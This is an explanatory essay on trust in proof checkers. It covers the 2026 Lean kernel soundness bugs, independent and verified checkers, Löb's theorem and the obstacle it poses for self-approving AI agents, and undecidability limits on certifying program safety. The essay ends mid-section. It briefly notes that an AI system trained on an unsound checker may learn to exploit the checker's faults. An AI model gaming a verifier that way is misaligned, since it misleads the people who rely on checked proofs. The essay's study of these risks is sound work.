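Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, published a postmortem on 1 August, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the discussion site Tildes. De Moura explains that the disproof relied on two unrelated faults. When a data type refers to itself inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees, Lean's kernel generates an auxiliary type. The kernel failed to check type arguments that did not appear in the auxiliary type. Nanoda did check them, but the older version mishandled projections, which extract one component from a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report.

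Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair to Lean, suggested that both faults surfaced at the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

According to *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, someone could exploit this fault even when the user ran Comparator, so the developers also urged people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda. A review of the kernel followed, and *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists fixes for five soundness faults, including the two from July. Two of the five could affect Comparator users who did not also run an external checker.

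The next faults were the three that OpenAI's Daniel Selsam reported, including "rec-missing-ih". The fixes reached users in *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* and are also in version 4.34.0. The table lists the main faults from July to September.

| Repaired in | What failed | Repair | Effect on other checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | The kernel allowed leftover temporary variables in some definitions | The kernel rejects them | Comparator unaffected |
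| 4.32.2 | The kernel left some type arguments of nested data types unchecked | The kernel checks them | Current nanoda unaffected; Lean4Lean shared the fault |
| 4.33.1 | The kernel's cache of equalities ("rec-missing-ih") | A cache of individual pairs | nanoda rejected the proofs |
| 4.33.1 | The kernel's test for whether a term is a proposition answered "no" when it could not tell | The kernel reports an error | nanoda shared the fault; Lean4Lean probably did not |
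| 4.33.1 | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | The runtime freezes the object concerned | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime unaffected |
| 4.33.1 | Old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers | Lean requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer | Checkers that don't use GMP unaffected |
| 4.34.0 | Compiled code for extracting part of a string disagreed with its logical definition | The developers removed the mismatch | Not a kernel fault |

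The security firm Trail of Bits found the last of these while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* includes a screenshot of Lean's editor marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The proof used native_decide, which takes the result of compiled code as an axiom, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean's command for listing axioms showed the extra axiom, and a user who permitted only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

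### A smaller kernel or more checkers?

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He acknowledged that people have found soundness faults in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too. He argued for a smaller kernel by pointing to features that LCF-style systems implement outside it. When an Isabelle user declares a new data type, a program outside the kernel constructs it from existing sets and functions and proves its induction principle, one inference at a time. If that program makes a mistake, a step fails and the user sees an error message.

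Lean's history largely supports Paulson. Carneiro writes that nobody reported a soundness fault in Lean 3's kernel during its whole release history. Lean 4's kernel added nested data types, built-in projections and fast arithmetic on large numbers, mostly to improve performance, and the faults of 2026 involved all three. But the comparison is not quite fair, because nobody used AI models of this strength to look for faults in Lean 3's kernel.

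Leaving such features out also has drawbacks. Lean 3 translated nested data types into simpler ones before passing them to its kernel, which was slow and did not work for every type that users might want. A smaller kernel also would not have prevented the memory fault in the runtime. Isabelle, too, has had a fault outside its rules of inference, in which parallel threads continued on the assumption that a stuck proof would succeed.

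Lean's developers concluded from the Collatz case that Lean needs more independent checkers, and their organisation promised to invest in hardening, testing and new implementations. According to the postmortem, a second kernel still protects users who run current versions of both kernels, because fooling both took two distinct faults.

Breitner had already started the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 to compare such checkers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* describes a test suite that includes both small files for individual features of Lean's type system and whole libraries, such as Mathlib, and it invites people to submit proofs that a checker should reject. In Breitner's (2026) discussion thread *Lean Kernel Arena*, James Hanson pointed out on the first day that the Arena showed nanoda accepting a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. Nanoda now rejects that test.

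According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, nanoda rejects all 97 invalid test files, accepts 148 of the 150 valid ones, and declines the other two. It checks Mathlib in 16 minutes. Its score on invalid files may be slightly too high, because the Arena records any failure of nanoda as a rejection.

Lean Kernel Arena now tests for the Collatz fault too, in *Test "nested-unused-param"*. Of the 19 programs listed, 15 reject the false proof, including Lean4Lean, which no longer has the fault. One declines the test and one crashes. The two that accept the proof are an old version of the official kernel and a program that reads the file without checking it.

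### When independent checkers fail together

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one invalid proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would then accept a randomly chosen invalid proof only one time in a million. This estimate is reasonable for honest mistakes, but not for a proof that someone found by searching for faults in the checkers, because that person needs only one invalid proof that both accept. Testing may find such a proof, but it cannot show that none exists.

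Checkers that share code can share faults. Lean4Lean had the Collatz fault because its treatment of data types is a translation of the official kernel's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* therefore calls it "not really an independent implementation". Other checkers, such as the experimental one in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, descend from nanoda, so the Arena provides fewer independent checks than it has programs.

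Checkers with separate code can still contain the same mistake. Nanoda is written in Rust and the official kernel in C++, but both treated a term as not being a proposition when they could not determine whether it was one. A proof can also exploit different faults in different checkers, as the Collatz disproof did.

Using both nanoda and Lean4Lean in addition to the official kernel would have helped, though neither checker would have been enough alone. The current version of nanoda rejected the proofs that exploited the nested-type and cache faults, and the memory fault did not affect it. It accepted the proof that exploited the test for propositions, but Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have that fault.

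Running more checkers does not catch errors in the input they share. Nanoda reads proofs exported by a program called lean4export, so the exporter is part of its trusted base. If the formal statement is wrong or an axiom is false, every checker will still accept the proof. The same would be true if Lean's theory were inconsistent.

All these faults matter more when AI systems write the proofs. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, argue that it doesn't matter how an AI system found a candidate proof, because the checker settles whether it is correct. This is true if the checker is sound, but a system that learns from an unsound checker's verdicts may learn to exploit the checker's faults, since training rewards any proof the checker accepts. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* therefore recommends the strictest available checking during training. Kang and Kim also report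 that in October 2026 OpenAI published more than seven hundred AI-generated manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and that its catalogue listed the review status of the formal proofs as unchecked.

### Checkers with correctness proofs

Another way to gain confidence in a checker is to prove that it accepts only correct proofs. Such a theorem may be about the checker's algorithm, its source code, or the machine code that runs. The table compares four such projects.

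| Checker | What people have proved | How far down the proof goes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle, for HOL Light's logic | Every theorem it outputs is valid in higher-order logic | Machine code | A model of the processor and operating system; the existence of certain large sets; the proof assistant HOL4 |
| MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq), for the core of Rocq | The checker accepts exactly the well-typed terms | The checker as a program in Rocq | Normalisation; the check that recursive functions end; Rocq's own kernel; the compiler that makes the checker run |
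| Lean4Lean, for Lean | Basic properties of the typing rules, but not yet the checker's correctness | Abstract theory | Unique typing and related conjectures, for the planned proof |
| Metamath Zero, for a simple logic of its own | Its designer specified the checker and the processor formally, and left the proof connecting them for later | Machine code, once complete | A model of the processor |

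Candle has the strongest theorem of the four. Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Kumar (who also published the Collatz disproof) and Thomas Sewell presented it in 2022. They combined a proof that HOL Light's rules are sound with the verified CakeML compiler, which had also produced the solver-proof checker cake_lpr. The theorem needs the assumption about large sets because proving a logic sound requires a theory stronger than the logic itself.

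MetaRocq deals with a more complicated theory. Its developers assume as an axiom that Rocq's guard checker, the part of the kernel that ensures recursive functions always end, works. Carneiro notes that the guard checker has been a source of soundness faults. He also reported in his 2025 paper that MetaRocq could not yet check Rocq's standard library because MetaRocq lacked some features of the full system.

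Carneiro worked in the opposite order with Lean4Lean. He first wrote a checker for the whole of Lean and left most of the correctness proof for later. The checker took 59 minutes to check Mathlib and its dependencies, compared with 45 for the official kernel. As of the 2025 paper, he had not formally specified what the kernel should generate when a user declares a data type. The Collatz fault was in the part of the official kernel that generates this output. The "rec-missing-ih" fault was in the cache of equalities, but the false proof used it to make that same part generate a broken recursor.

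Lean4Lean copies the official kernel so closely that most of the faults Carneiro found in one were also in the other. This makes it a weak independent check, but a proof about Lean4Lean is more useful because of the similarity, and Carneiro hopes that verifying it will also provide evidence about the official kernel.

Trust in Lean also depends on whether its theory is consistent. Carneiro's 2019 thesis showed that an earlier version is, assuming that standard set theory remains consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals added. These are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. The proof does not apply directly to Lean 4, whose nested data types and new rules for structures change the theory, though Carneiro expects the main results to carry over.

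Even a complete proof about Lean4Lean's source code would not have ruled out the memory fault, because Lean4Lean runs on Lean's runtime. Candle's theorem, by contrast, covers memory management and arithmetic on large numbers, because CakeML's developers verified the code for both. Candle's users still rely on the processor behaving like the model in the proof.

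## Can a formal system, or an agent that relies on one, vouch for its own proofs?

By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The correctness proof for Candle therefore had to assume that large sets exist. By Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements that it already proves. This is a problem for a proposed kind of AI system that acts only on proofs and approves its successors by the same standard.

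### Löb's theorem in ten lines

Let T be a theory that contains Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise. Arithmetic can encode formulas and proofs as numbers, so T can express "A has a proof in T". We write □A for this sentence. The argument needs three facts about it:

- D1: If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because a proof is a finite object and T can carry out the calculation that checks it. D2 holds because modus ponens turns a proof of A → B and a proof of A into a proof of B. D3 is D1 stated and proved inside T.

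The argument also needs a self-referential sentence. For any sentence A, Gödel's method gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → A, which means "if L has a proof, then A".

Löb's theorem says that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. Suppose T does prove □A → A. Then it also proves each of these lines:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → A) | choice of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → A)) | D1, line 1 |
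| 3 | □L → □(□L → A) | D2, line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □A) | D2, line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 6 | □L → □A | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → A | line 6 and □A → A |
| 8 | L | choice of L, line 7 |
| 9 | □L | D1, line 8 |
| 10 | A | lines 7 and 9 |

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is 0 = 1. T refutes 0 = 1, so in T, "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 has no proof". We write Con(T) for this second sentence, which means that T is consistent. If T proves Con(T), it also proves "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", so it proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

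Löb's argument does not apply to J. Barkley Rosser's provability formula, which does not satisfy all three conditions. Rosser's formula counts a proof of A only if there is no shorter proof of "not A". In a consistent theory, the same statements are provable in Rosser's sense as in the ordinary sense. Yet Peano arithmetic proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense, because it has a short proof that 0 ≠ 1 and proves that none of the finitely many shorter proofs ends in 0 = 1.

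Dan Willard kept the ordinary idea of provability and weakened arithmetic instead. His self-verifying theories include an axiom that states their own consistency, and he proved that adding it creates no contradiction. None of them can prove that every two numbers have a product. In those that can prove that every two numbers have a sum, the consistency axiom covers only proofs that restrict the use of lemmas. To cover ordinary proofs, Willard also had to give up the theorem that every number has a successor. Proofs about programs routinely use such facts, so few people could work in these theories.

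### What consistency is enough for

If T proves a universal claim, T's consistency is enough to guarantee that the claim is true. Kang and Kim show this using the claim that a program never violates its specification. Suppose T proves this claim but it is false. Then some input leads to a violation after finitely many steps. T can also prove that this violation occurs by working through those steps, so T is inconsistent.

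Consistency does not guarantee that the existence claims a theory proves are true. Let T be Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". As in the earlier argument about proof lengths, T is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. T proves that a program searching through all proofs in Peano arithmetic for a proof of 0 = 1 will find one and halt, but the program runs forever. Similarly, a consistent theory could prove that a server will eventually reply when it never will. To believe such a proof, we have to assume that the theory proves no false existence claims, and for more complicated statements we have to assume still more about its soundness.

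A stronger theory can prove that T is consistent, but then that theory's own consistency is in question, and so on without end. Kang and Kim still see a benefit in proofs. Without them, each new program raises a new universal claim, whereas programs with proofs in T all depend on the single claim that T is consistent, which mathematicians have examined for a century.

### Proving consistency case by case

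In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) argues that Gödel's theorem does not settle the question Hilbert asked. He reads Hilbert as treating consistency as an infinite series of claims, one for each derivation D, that D is free of contradictions. A proof of the series consists of an operation that turns each D into a proof of the claim about D, and a proof that the operation always works. Artemov calls this pair a selector proof and constructs one for the consistency of Peano arithmetic inside Peano arithmetic.

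Given a derivation D, his operation builds a proof in four steps:

1. Find a number n that limits how deeply the formulas in D nest "for all" and "there exists".
2. Write down a definition of truth for formulas up to that limit. Peano arithmetic has such a definition for each n, though by Tarski's theorem it has none that covers all formulas.
3. Go through D and prove that each axiom in it is true and that each rule leads from truths to truths.
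4. Since 0 = 1 is not true under this definition, conclude that D does not end in 0 = 1.

Artemov's result is consistent with Gödel's theorem. Peano arithmetic proves "for every x, there is a proof that x is not a proof of 0 = 1", but cannot infer "no x is a proof of 0 = 1". *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) uses a lemma by Gadsby to show that Peano arithmetic could make that inference, and so prove Con(PA), if all the proofs that the operation builds used the same finite set of axioms. Gödel's theorem therefore rules out selector proofs of this kind. It does not rule out Artemov's, because derivations with more complicated formulas require stronger instances of induction.

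He holds that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than Hilbert meant by consistency. In unintended versions of the whole numbers, "for every x" also ranges over extra objects, and one may satisfy the formula for "is a proof of 0 = 1" without encoding any real derivation. *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), an early version of the argument, claimed that Con(PA) "distorted the original notion of consistency".

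There is a simple selector proof of the same thing. Given D, the selector checks whether it is a proof of 0 = 1. If it is not, the selector outputs the calculation that shows this. If it is, then every statement has a proof, including "D is not a proof of 0 = 1", and the selector outputs that proof. Peano arithmetic can prove that this operation always works, but that does not show whether Peano arithmetic is consistent.

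Artemov discusses this example and excludes it as "gerrymandered" because no genuine informal consistency proof corresponds to it. He adds that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also depends on an informal judgement, because it requires preferring Gödel's formula to Rosser's. That is a fair reply about the meaning of consistency, but a proof checker cannot apply his test. It would accept the trivial selector proof as readily as the serious one, so its acceptance is no evidence of consistency. Any evidence comes from the informal argument about truth, which someone who doubts the induction axioms has no reason to accept.

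Selector proofs are more than a trick, because they don't work for every theory. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire pointed out to Artemov in 2019 that Peano arithmetic (PA) has no selector proof of the consistency of any theory that includes PA's axioms and Con(PA). In *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025), Gadsby shows that PA does have selector proofs of the consistency of infinitely many other sound extensions of PA.

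### HOL's soundness, proved in HOL

Higher-order logic (HOL) is the logic of two related proof assistants, HOL Light and HOL4. Several people have proved in HOL that HOL is sound, but they had to assume something that HOL does not prove. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) distinguishes the "outer" HOL, where the proof is carried out, from the "inner" HOL, whose formulas and proofs are the data that the proof is about.

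The soundness proof interprets each type of inner HOL as a non-empty set and each term as a member of the set for its type. It then shows that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. This requires a collection of sets large enough to interpret every inner type. If outer HOL could prove that such a collection exists, it would prove its own consistency, so the soundness proof has to assume that the collection exists.

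Harrison carried out a first version in HOL Light in 2006, without the rules for defining new constants and types. His theorem about HOL without its axiom of infinity needs no extra axiom, because that system is weaker than the HOL in which he proved the theorem. His theorem about full HOL assumes a larger universe of sets. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added those rules and made the universe of sets a parameter, so that the theorem holds for any type whose members behave like sets.

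Fallenstein and Kumar then showed that such a type exists if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This is an uncountable size that one cannot reach by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. This assumption is stronger than the soundness proof needs, but set theorists have studied it for a long time, which gives some confidence that the formal axioms for sets are right.

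| Proof | What it establishes in HOL | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison, first theorem | HOL without infinity is consistent | None |
| Harrison, second theorem | HOL without definitions is consistent | A larger universe of sets |
| Kumar and colleagues | HOL with definitions is sound and consistent | A type that satisfies axioms of set theory, including infinity |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | If a given statement has a proof in inner HOL, it is true | A strongly inaccessible cardinal larger than HOL's basic infinite type |

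These proofs cannot reassure someone who suspects that HOL is inconsistent, since an inconsistent HOL would also prove its own soundness. They are more useful for finding mistakes in particular rules. If a rule for definitions lacked a necessary condition, the proof that it preserves truth could not be completed. In *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach built on Kumar and colleagues' work to prove the consistency of a version of HOL in which one constant can have different definitions at different types.

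The last row of the table requires an extra proof, because soundness shows only that a provable inner formula is true in a model, where "number" or "successor" might not mean what they mean outside it. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that takes a statement and proves that its inner copy means the same in the model as the statement does outside it. Combined with soundness, this gives "if the inner copy has a proof, then the statement is true". The program can produce such a theorem even for a false statement, because the theorem is conditional. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the outer theory has an axiom that the inner one lacks.

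### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI systems that build or rewrite AI systems. They announced a draft of the work in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. "Tiling" agents approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, like tiles in a repeating pattern.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves a goal G. It is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule but searches for proofs faster. Before building the successor, the agent must prove in T that the successor's actions will achieve G.

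The agent can read the successor's program, so it can prove that the successor performs an action b only if T proves b → G, meaning "if the successor performs b, then G". To conclude that b really does lead to G, the agent needs

□(b → G) → (b → G)

for every action b that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T also proves b → G. So the agent would have to establish in advance that each possible action achieves G, and then it would not need the successor to find the proofs. If b would in fact be a disaster, a sound T cannot even prove that the successor will never find a proof in favour of b. This is the Löbian obstacle.

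Fallenstein and Kumar give a more practical example. An operating system must never overwrite a certain file, but it can replace itself with an updated version if someone supplies a proof that the update is safe. If updates cannot change the replacement mechanism, engineers can prove once, from outside, that the proof checker and its logic are sound. The obstacle appears when an update may also change the mechanism, because each version then has to establish that the next version's reasoning is safe.

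Löb's theorem rules out only general trust in proofs that the agent has not seen. For any particular list of formulas t, T proves "if t is a proof of A, then A". If t is a proof of A, then T proves A, and the conditional follows. If t is not a proof of A, T proves this by calculation, and the conditional follows because its "if" part is false. The agent can therefore act on a proof from its successor after checking it line by line, as a proof checker does.

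Artemov's selector proofs do not provide that trust. He argues that they remove a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI, but he also proves that they add no new theorems to Peano arithmetic, so Löb's theorem still applies.

Logics of knowledge and belief have the same problem. The ten-line proof uses only D1 to D3 and the sentence L, so it also works when □A means "the agent knows A". Standard logics of knowledge satisfy the three conditions and also have the axiom □A → A, because what one knows is true, so every statement follows if their language allows sentences such as L. In standard logics of belief, the weaker axiom that the agent does not believe a contradiction is enough to derive a contradiction. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) concludes that these logics, which underlie most models of agency in game theory and computer science, are unsuitable for agents that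 reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

### Changing what permits an action

An agent sometimes needs only a different rule for when to act. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that may perform an action once it has proved a statement A. Its assistant, which uses the same theory, reports that A has a proof. The machine cannot infer A from this report, but its programmers can also let it act on a proof of □A, the statement that A is provable.

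That rule does not cover everything one would want. The machine may prove "A or □A" without proving either half. It may also prove that A(n) has a proof for every n without proving "A(n) for every n". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether one could design a theory that always proves the second when it proves the first. Weaver showed that no consistent theory of the usual kind has this property. Let A(n) be the statement that n is not a proof of 0 = 1. T can prove that every A(n) has a proof, by the argument behind the easy selector proof, so if T had the property, it would also prove Con(T).

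Weaver's own solution adds a predicate, "assertible", to the language. It includes an axiom that if A holds then A is assertible, but no axiom for the converse. The extended theory can prove that everything it proves is assertible, and the programmers let the machine act whenever it proves that a suitable statement is assertible. This covers both missing cases.

The programmers still have to be confident in the original theory. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the extended theory never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves that one is assertible. Consistency is not enough, because if the original theory is Peano arithmetic with the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the extended theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the machine would act on it.

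Approving a successor that acts on its own is harder, because the machine has to approve all the successor's future judgements at once. Weaver points out that restricting the successor to proving theorems avoids this.

The proof assistant Milawa, which Fallenstein and Kumar describe, avoids the question of truth. Users can replace its whole proof checker if they prove that the old checker could already prove everything the new one accepts. The new checker can allow shorter proofs, but it can't prove anything the old one couldn't.

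### Approving successors without full self-trust

An agent can also approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Suppose a sequence of theories begins with T₀, and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the axioms "if Tₙ proves A, then A" for every sentence A. An agent that uses T₅ can then approve a successor that uses T₄, and so on down to T₀. The line ends after five successors because an agent that uses T₀ cannot approve another agent that uses T₀. Each successor can also prove less than the agent before it. Turing and Solomon Feferman studied such sequences in the upward direction, in which each theory gains an axiom about the trustworthiness of the earlier ones.

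Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue forever without the theories falling below some fixed strength. One is parametric polymorphism, which adds a name, κ, for an unspecified whole number. In its simplest form, the theory has this axiom for every formula φ: if κ is greater than 0 and this same theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

The axioms are true for every value of κ, by induction. If κ is 0, they are vacuously true. If they are true when κ is n, then so is everything that follows from them, so φ(n) is true for every theorem φ(κ). This is what the axioms mean when κ is n + 1, so they are true for that value too.

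For the operating system, let φ(κ) be the statement "under the new version, the file survives the next κ updates". Each version installs an update only if it has a proof of φ(κ). The current version can then infer that the file will survive the next update and κ − 1 more after it, or κ in total. It therefore meets the same standard, and every version can use the same theory. But no version proves that the file will survive forever. Someone outside the system has to draw that conclusion, by noticing that the axioms hold for every value of κ.

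Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a version of this idea, which they call model polymorphism, in HOL4. Let LCA(t) mean that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, one above the other. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it has a proof that, for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v). Outer HOL derives Safe(t, v) from this proof and LCA(t + 1). So if LCA(t + 1) holds, the version in use is safe for t + 1 updates, which is the same guarantee it requires of its successors. Each step uses up one inaccessible cardinal and one of the remaining updates.

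At the top, people have to assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar derive this from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal whose size equals the number of inaccessible cardinals below it. This is a much stronger assumption than the existence of a single inaccessible cardinal, though not an unusual one in set theory. They automated the proofs of the reflection principles but left building a self-modifying system to future work.

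Weaver combines his assertibility predicate with an endless decreasing list of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, and so on. The first agent must prove that its action makes the goal "assertibly assertibly … true", with κ₁ repetitions, the second needs κ₂ repetitions, and so on. Each agent can then approve the next. Actual whole numbers cannot decrease forever, and Weaver admits that the system is nonstandard. The system also allows every agent to do nothing except activate its successor, since each activation would meet the standard even though no agent ever achieved the goal.

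### Degrees of belief

Löb's theorem is about proof, so an agent that acts on probabilities may escape it. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that one can assign probabilities to the sentences of a language that can also describe those probabilities. If the probability of a sentence A lies strictly between two fractions a and b, then the sentence "the probability of A is strictly between a and b" has probability 1. An agent with these beliefs can know its own probabilities to any accuracy, but not exactly. The proof shows that such an assignment exists but doesn't give a program that computes it.

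In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a program, called a logical inductor, that treats the probabilities of mathematical sentences as prices. It updates them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses. In the long run, it comes to trust its own later, better-informed probabilities. The probability it assigns on day n to Peano arithmetic having no proof of a contradiction with up to 2ⁿ symbols approaches 1 as n grows. The probability of Con(PA), which states that there is no such proof of any length, approaches a limit below 1. But the theorems describe only the long run and give no bound on when the probabilities become reliable, and the program is far too slow to use.

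Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners. They note that Armstrong did not show that such agents tile, and they sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a hypothetical program that revises numerical estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. Such a program might reasonably change its estimate after learning that a good argument exists, without seeing it. The paper describes it as plausible that Löb's theorem is no obstacle here, but includes no such program to test yet.

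*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives another reason to use probabilities. The book argues that if an agent's goal concerns its environment, any proof about the goal depends on assumed probabilities for what the agent will observe, so the proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. A proof indeed cannot make its assumptions more certain, but it can rule out mistakes in the reasoning that starts from them.

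### Programs that look for proofs about each other

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use. In cousin_it's puzzle, a program searches for a proof that it returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds one within its length limit and 0 otherwise. Both outputs seem consistent with this description. Let A be "the program returns 1". If the search had no length limit, T could prove □A → A from the program's code, so by Löb's theorem T would prove A. The program would then find a proof and return 1.

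The same reasoning can make two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect if the other program's code differs even trivially. Bárász and colleagues instead studied FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

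Suppose two copies of FairBot play each other, and let C be the statement that both cooperate. If C has a proof, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. T can prove this implication, □C → C, so by Löb's theorem T proves C.

A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point, and the ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not show that the proof is short enough to find. Andrew Critch proved a version for bounded searches in 2016. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and suppose a formal system T proves that, for all large k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k, then T proves p(k) for all large k.

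Critch's proof follows the ten lines but puts a length limit on each □. D3 adds the most length, because a proof that "L has a proof of a given length" can be longer than the proof of L, and the limit f(k) must allow for this. A single proof then covers all large k. Applying it to a particular k requires writing down k, which takes a number of digits proportional to log k. For large enough k, the finished proof therefore has fewer than k symbols.

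Two FairBots that each search proofs of up to k symbols therefore cooperate if k is large enough. Their source code and limits can differ, provided that both limits are large enough and T can prove how both programs work. They also do not need a proof that T is sound. If T is consistent, a FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that halts and defects against it, because the steps of the opponent's computation give a proof in T that it defects.

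Finding the proof by brute force takes time exponential in its length, which is impractical even for proofs of a few hundred symbols. A program could instead quickly check a proof supplied by its opponent.

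## Does undecidability rule out proofs that programs are safe?

No, a particular program can have a proof of safety that a machine can check, even though undecidability rules out a single procedure that correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe. In any given theory, though, some safe programs have no such proof. Several papers about AI conclude more from these theorems than the theorems support.

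### Three requirements

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs from an AI assistant and has to decide which of them may run. He considers three requirements separately:

- Safety: the program never performs a forbidden action X, such as deleting a backup.
- Response: the program eventually gives a valid answer to every input.
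- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same outputs in the same order, whichever value a secret bit has.

A procedure that decided safety would also decide halting. Given any program M, we can write a new program that runs M with no effect on the outside world, then does X if M finishes. The new program does X exactly when M halts. If we could decide whether the new program is safe, we would know whether M halts, and no program can decide that for every M.

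### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a general result of this kind, known as Rice's theorem. Every program computes a function, which is undefined for inputs on which the program runs forever. If some of these functions have a property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program's function has the property.

The proof uses nearly the same construction. Suppose the function that is undefined everywhere lacks the property (if it has it, consider the opposite property instead). Let Q be a program whose function has the property. For any program M, we can write another that runs M and then behaves like Q. If M halts, this new program computes the same function as Q, and otherwise its function is undefined everywhere. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore also decide halting.

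Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, state the theorem too broadly, as if it covered every property that some Turing machines have and others lack. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that a program can decide whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. A program can also decide whether another program finishes within 100 steps on a given input, by running it for up to 100 steps.

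Rice's theorem does not quite cover safety either, because two programs can compute the same function although only one of them does X along the way. Kang and Kim therefore use the direct construction. They assume that at least one program is unsafe, and that running M first neither causes a violation nor prevents a later one. The requirement "never does X in the first 1,000 steps" fails the second assumption, because running M first can delay X beyond the limit. A program can decide this requirement for any given input.

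### Which verdicts have certificates

If a program halts, the number of steps it takes is a certificate that it halts, which a checker can verify by running the program for that many steps. But no checker can have certificates for all programs that run forever and no others, since halting would then be decidable.

Pérez-Acle uses this fact to examine which verdicts about the three requirements could always come with a certificate. For each verdict that could not, he constructs a program for which the verdict is correct exactly when M runs forever.

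| Requirement | Complies exactly when M runs forever | Violates exactly when M runs forever |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Run M, then do X | None exists for every M |
| Confidentiality | Run M, then publish the secret bit | If the secret bit is 0, publish 0. If it is 1, run M, then publish 0 |
| Response | On input n, run M for n steps. If M has halted, loop forever; otherwise answer 0 | On any input, run M, then answer 0 |

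A checker can confirm every violation of safety, because the number of steps before the program does X is a certificate, but it cannot confirm every case of compliance. For response and confidentiality, it can confirm neither every violation nor every case of compliance.

The result for confidentiality depends on what the observer can see. Pérez-Acle's observer sees the outputs and their order but has no clock, so it cannot distinguish a program that has stopped publishing from one that is slow. If the observer could time each output, any difference between the two runs would appear after finitely many steps, and a checker could confirm every leak. Adding a deadline has a similar effect on response, because a missed deadline also appears after finitely many steps.

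Pérez-Acle also proves a general test for requirements that depend only on a program's visible behaviour. A checker can confirm every compliant program exactly when an algorithm can list finite records of behaviour such that a program complies if and only if its behaviour includes one of them. "On input 0, calls the audit function before writing anything" passes this test. "Never does X" fails it, because a program that has done nothing so far may still do X.

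### A safe program that the rules leave out

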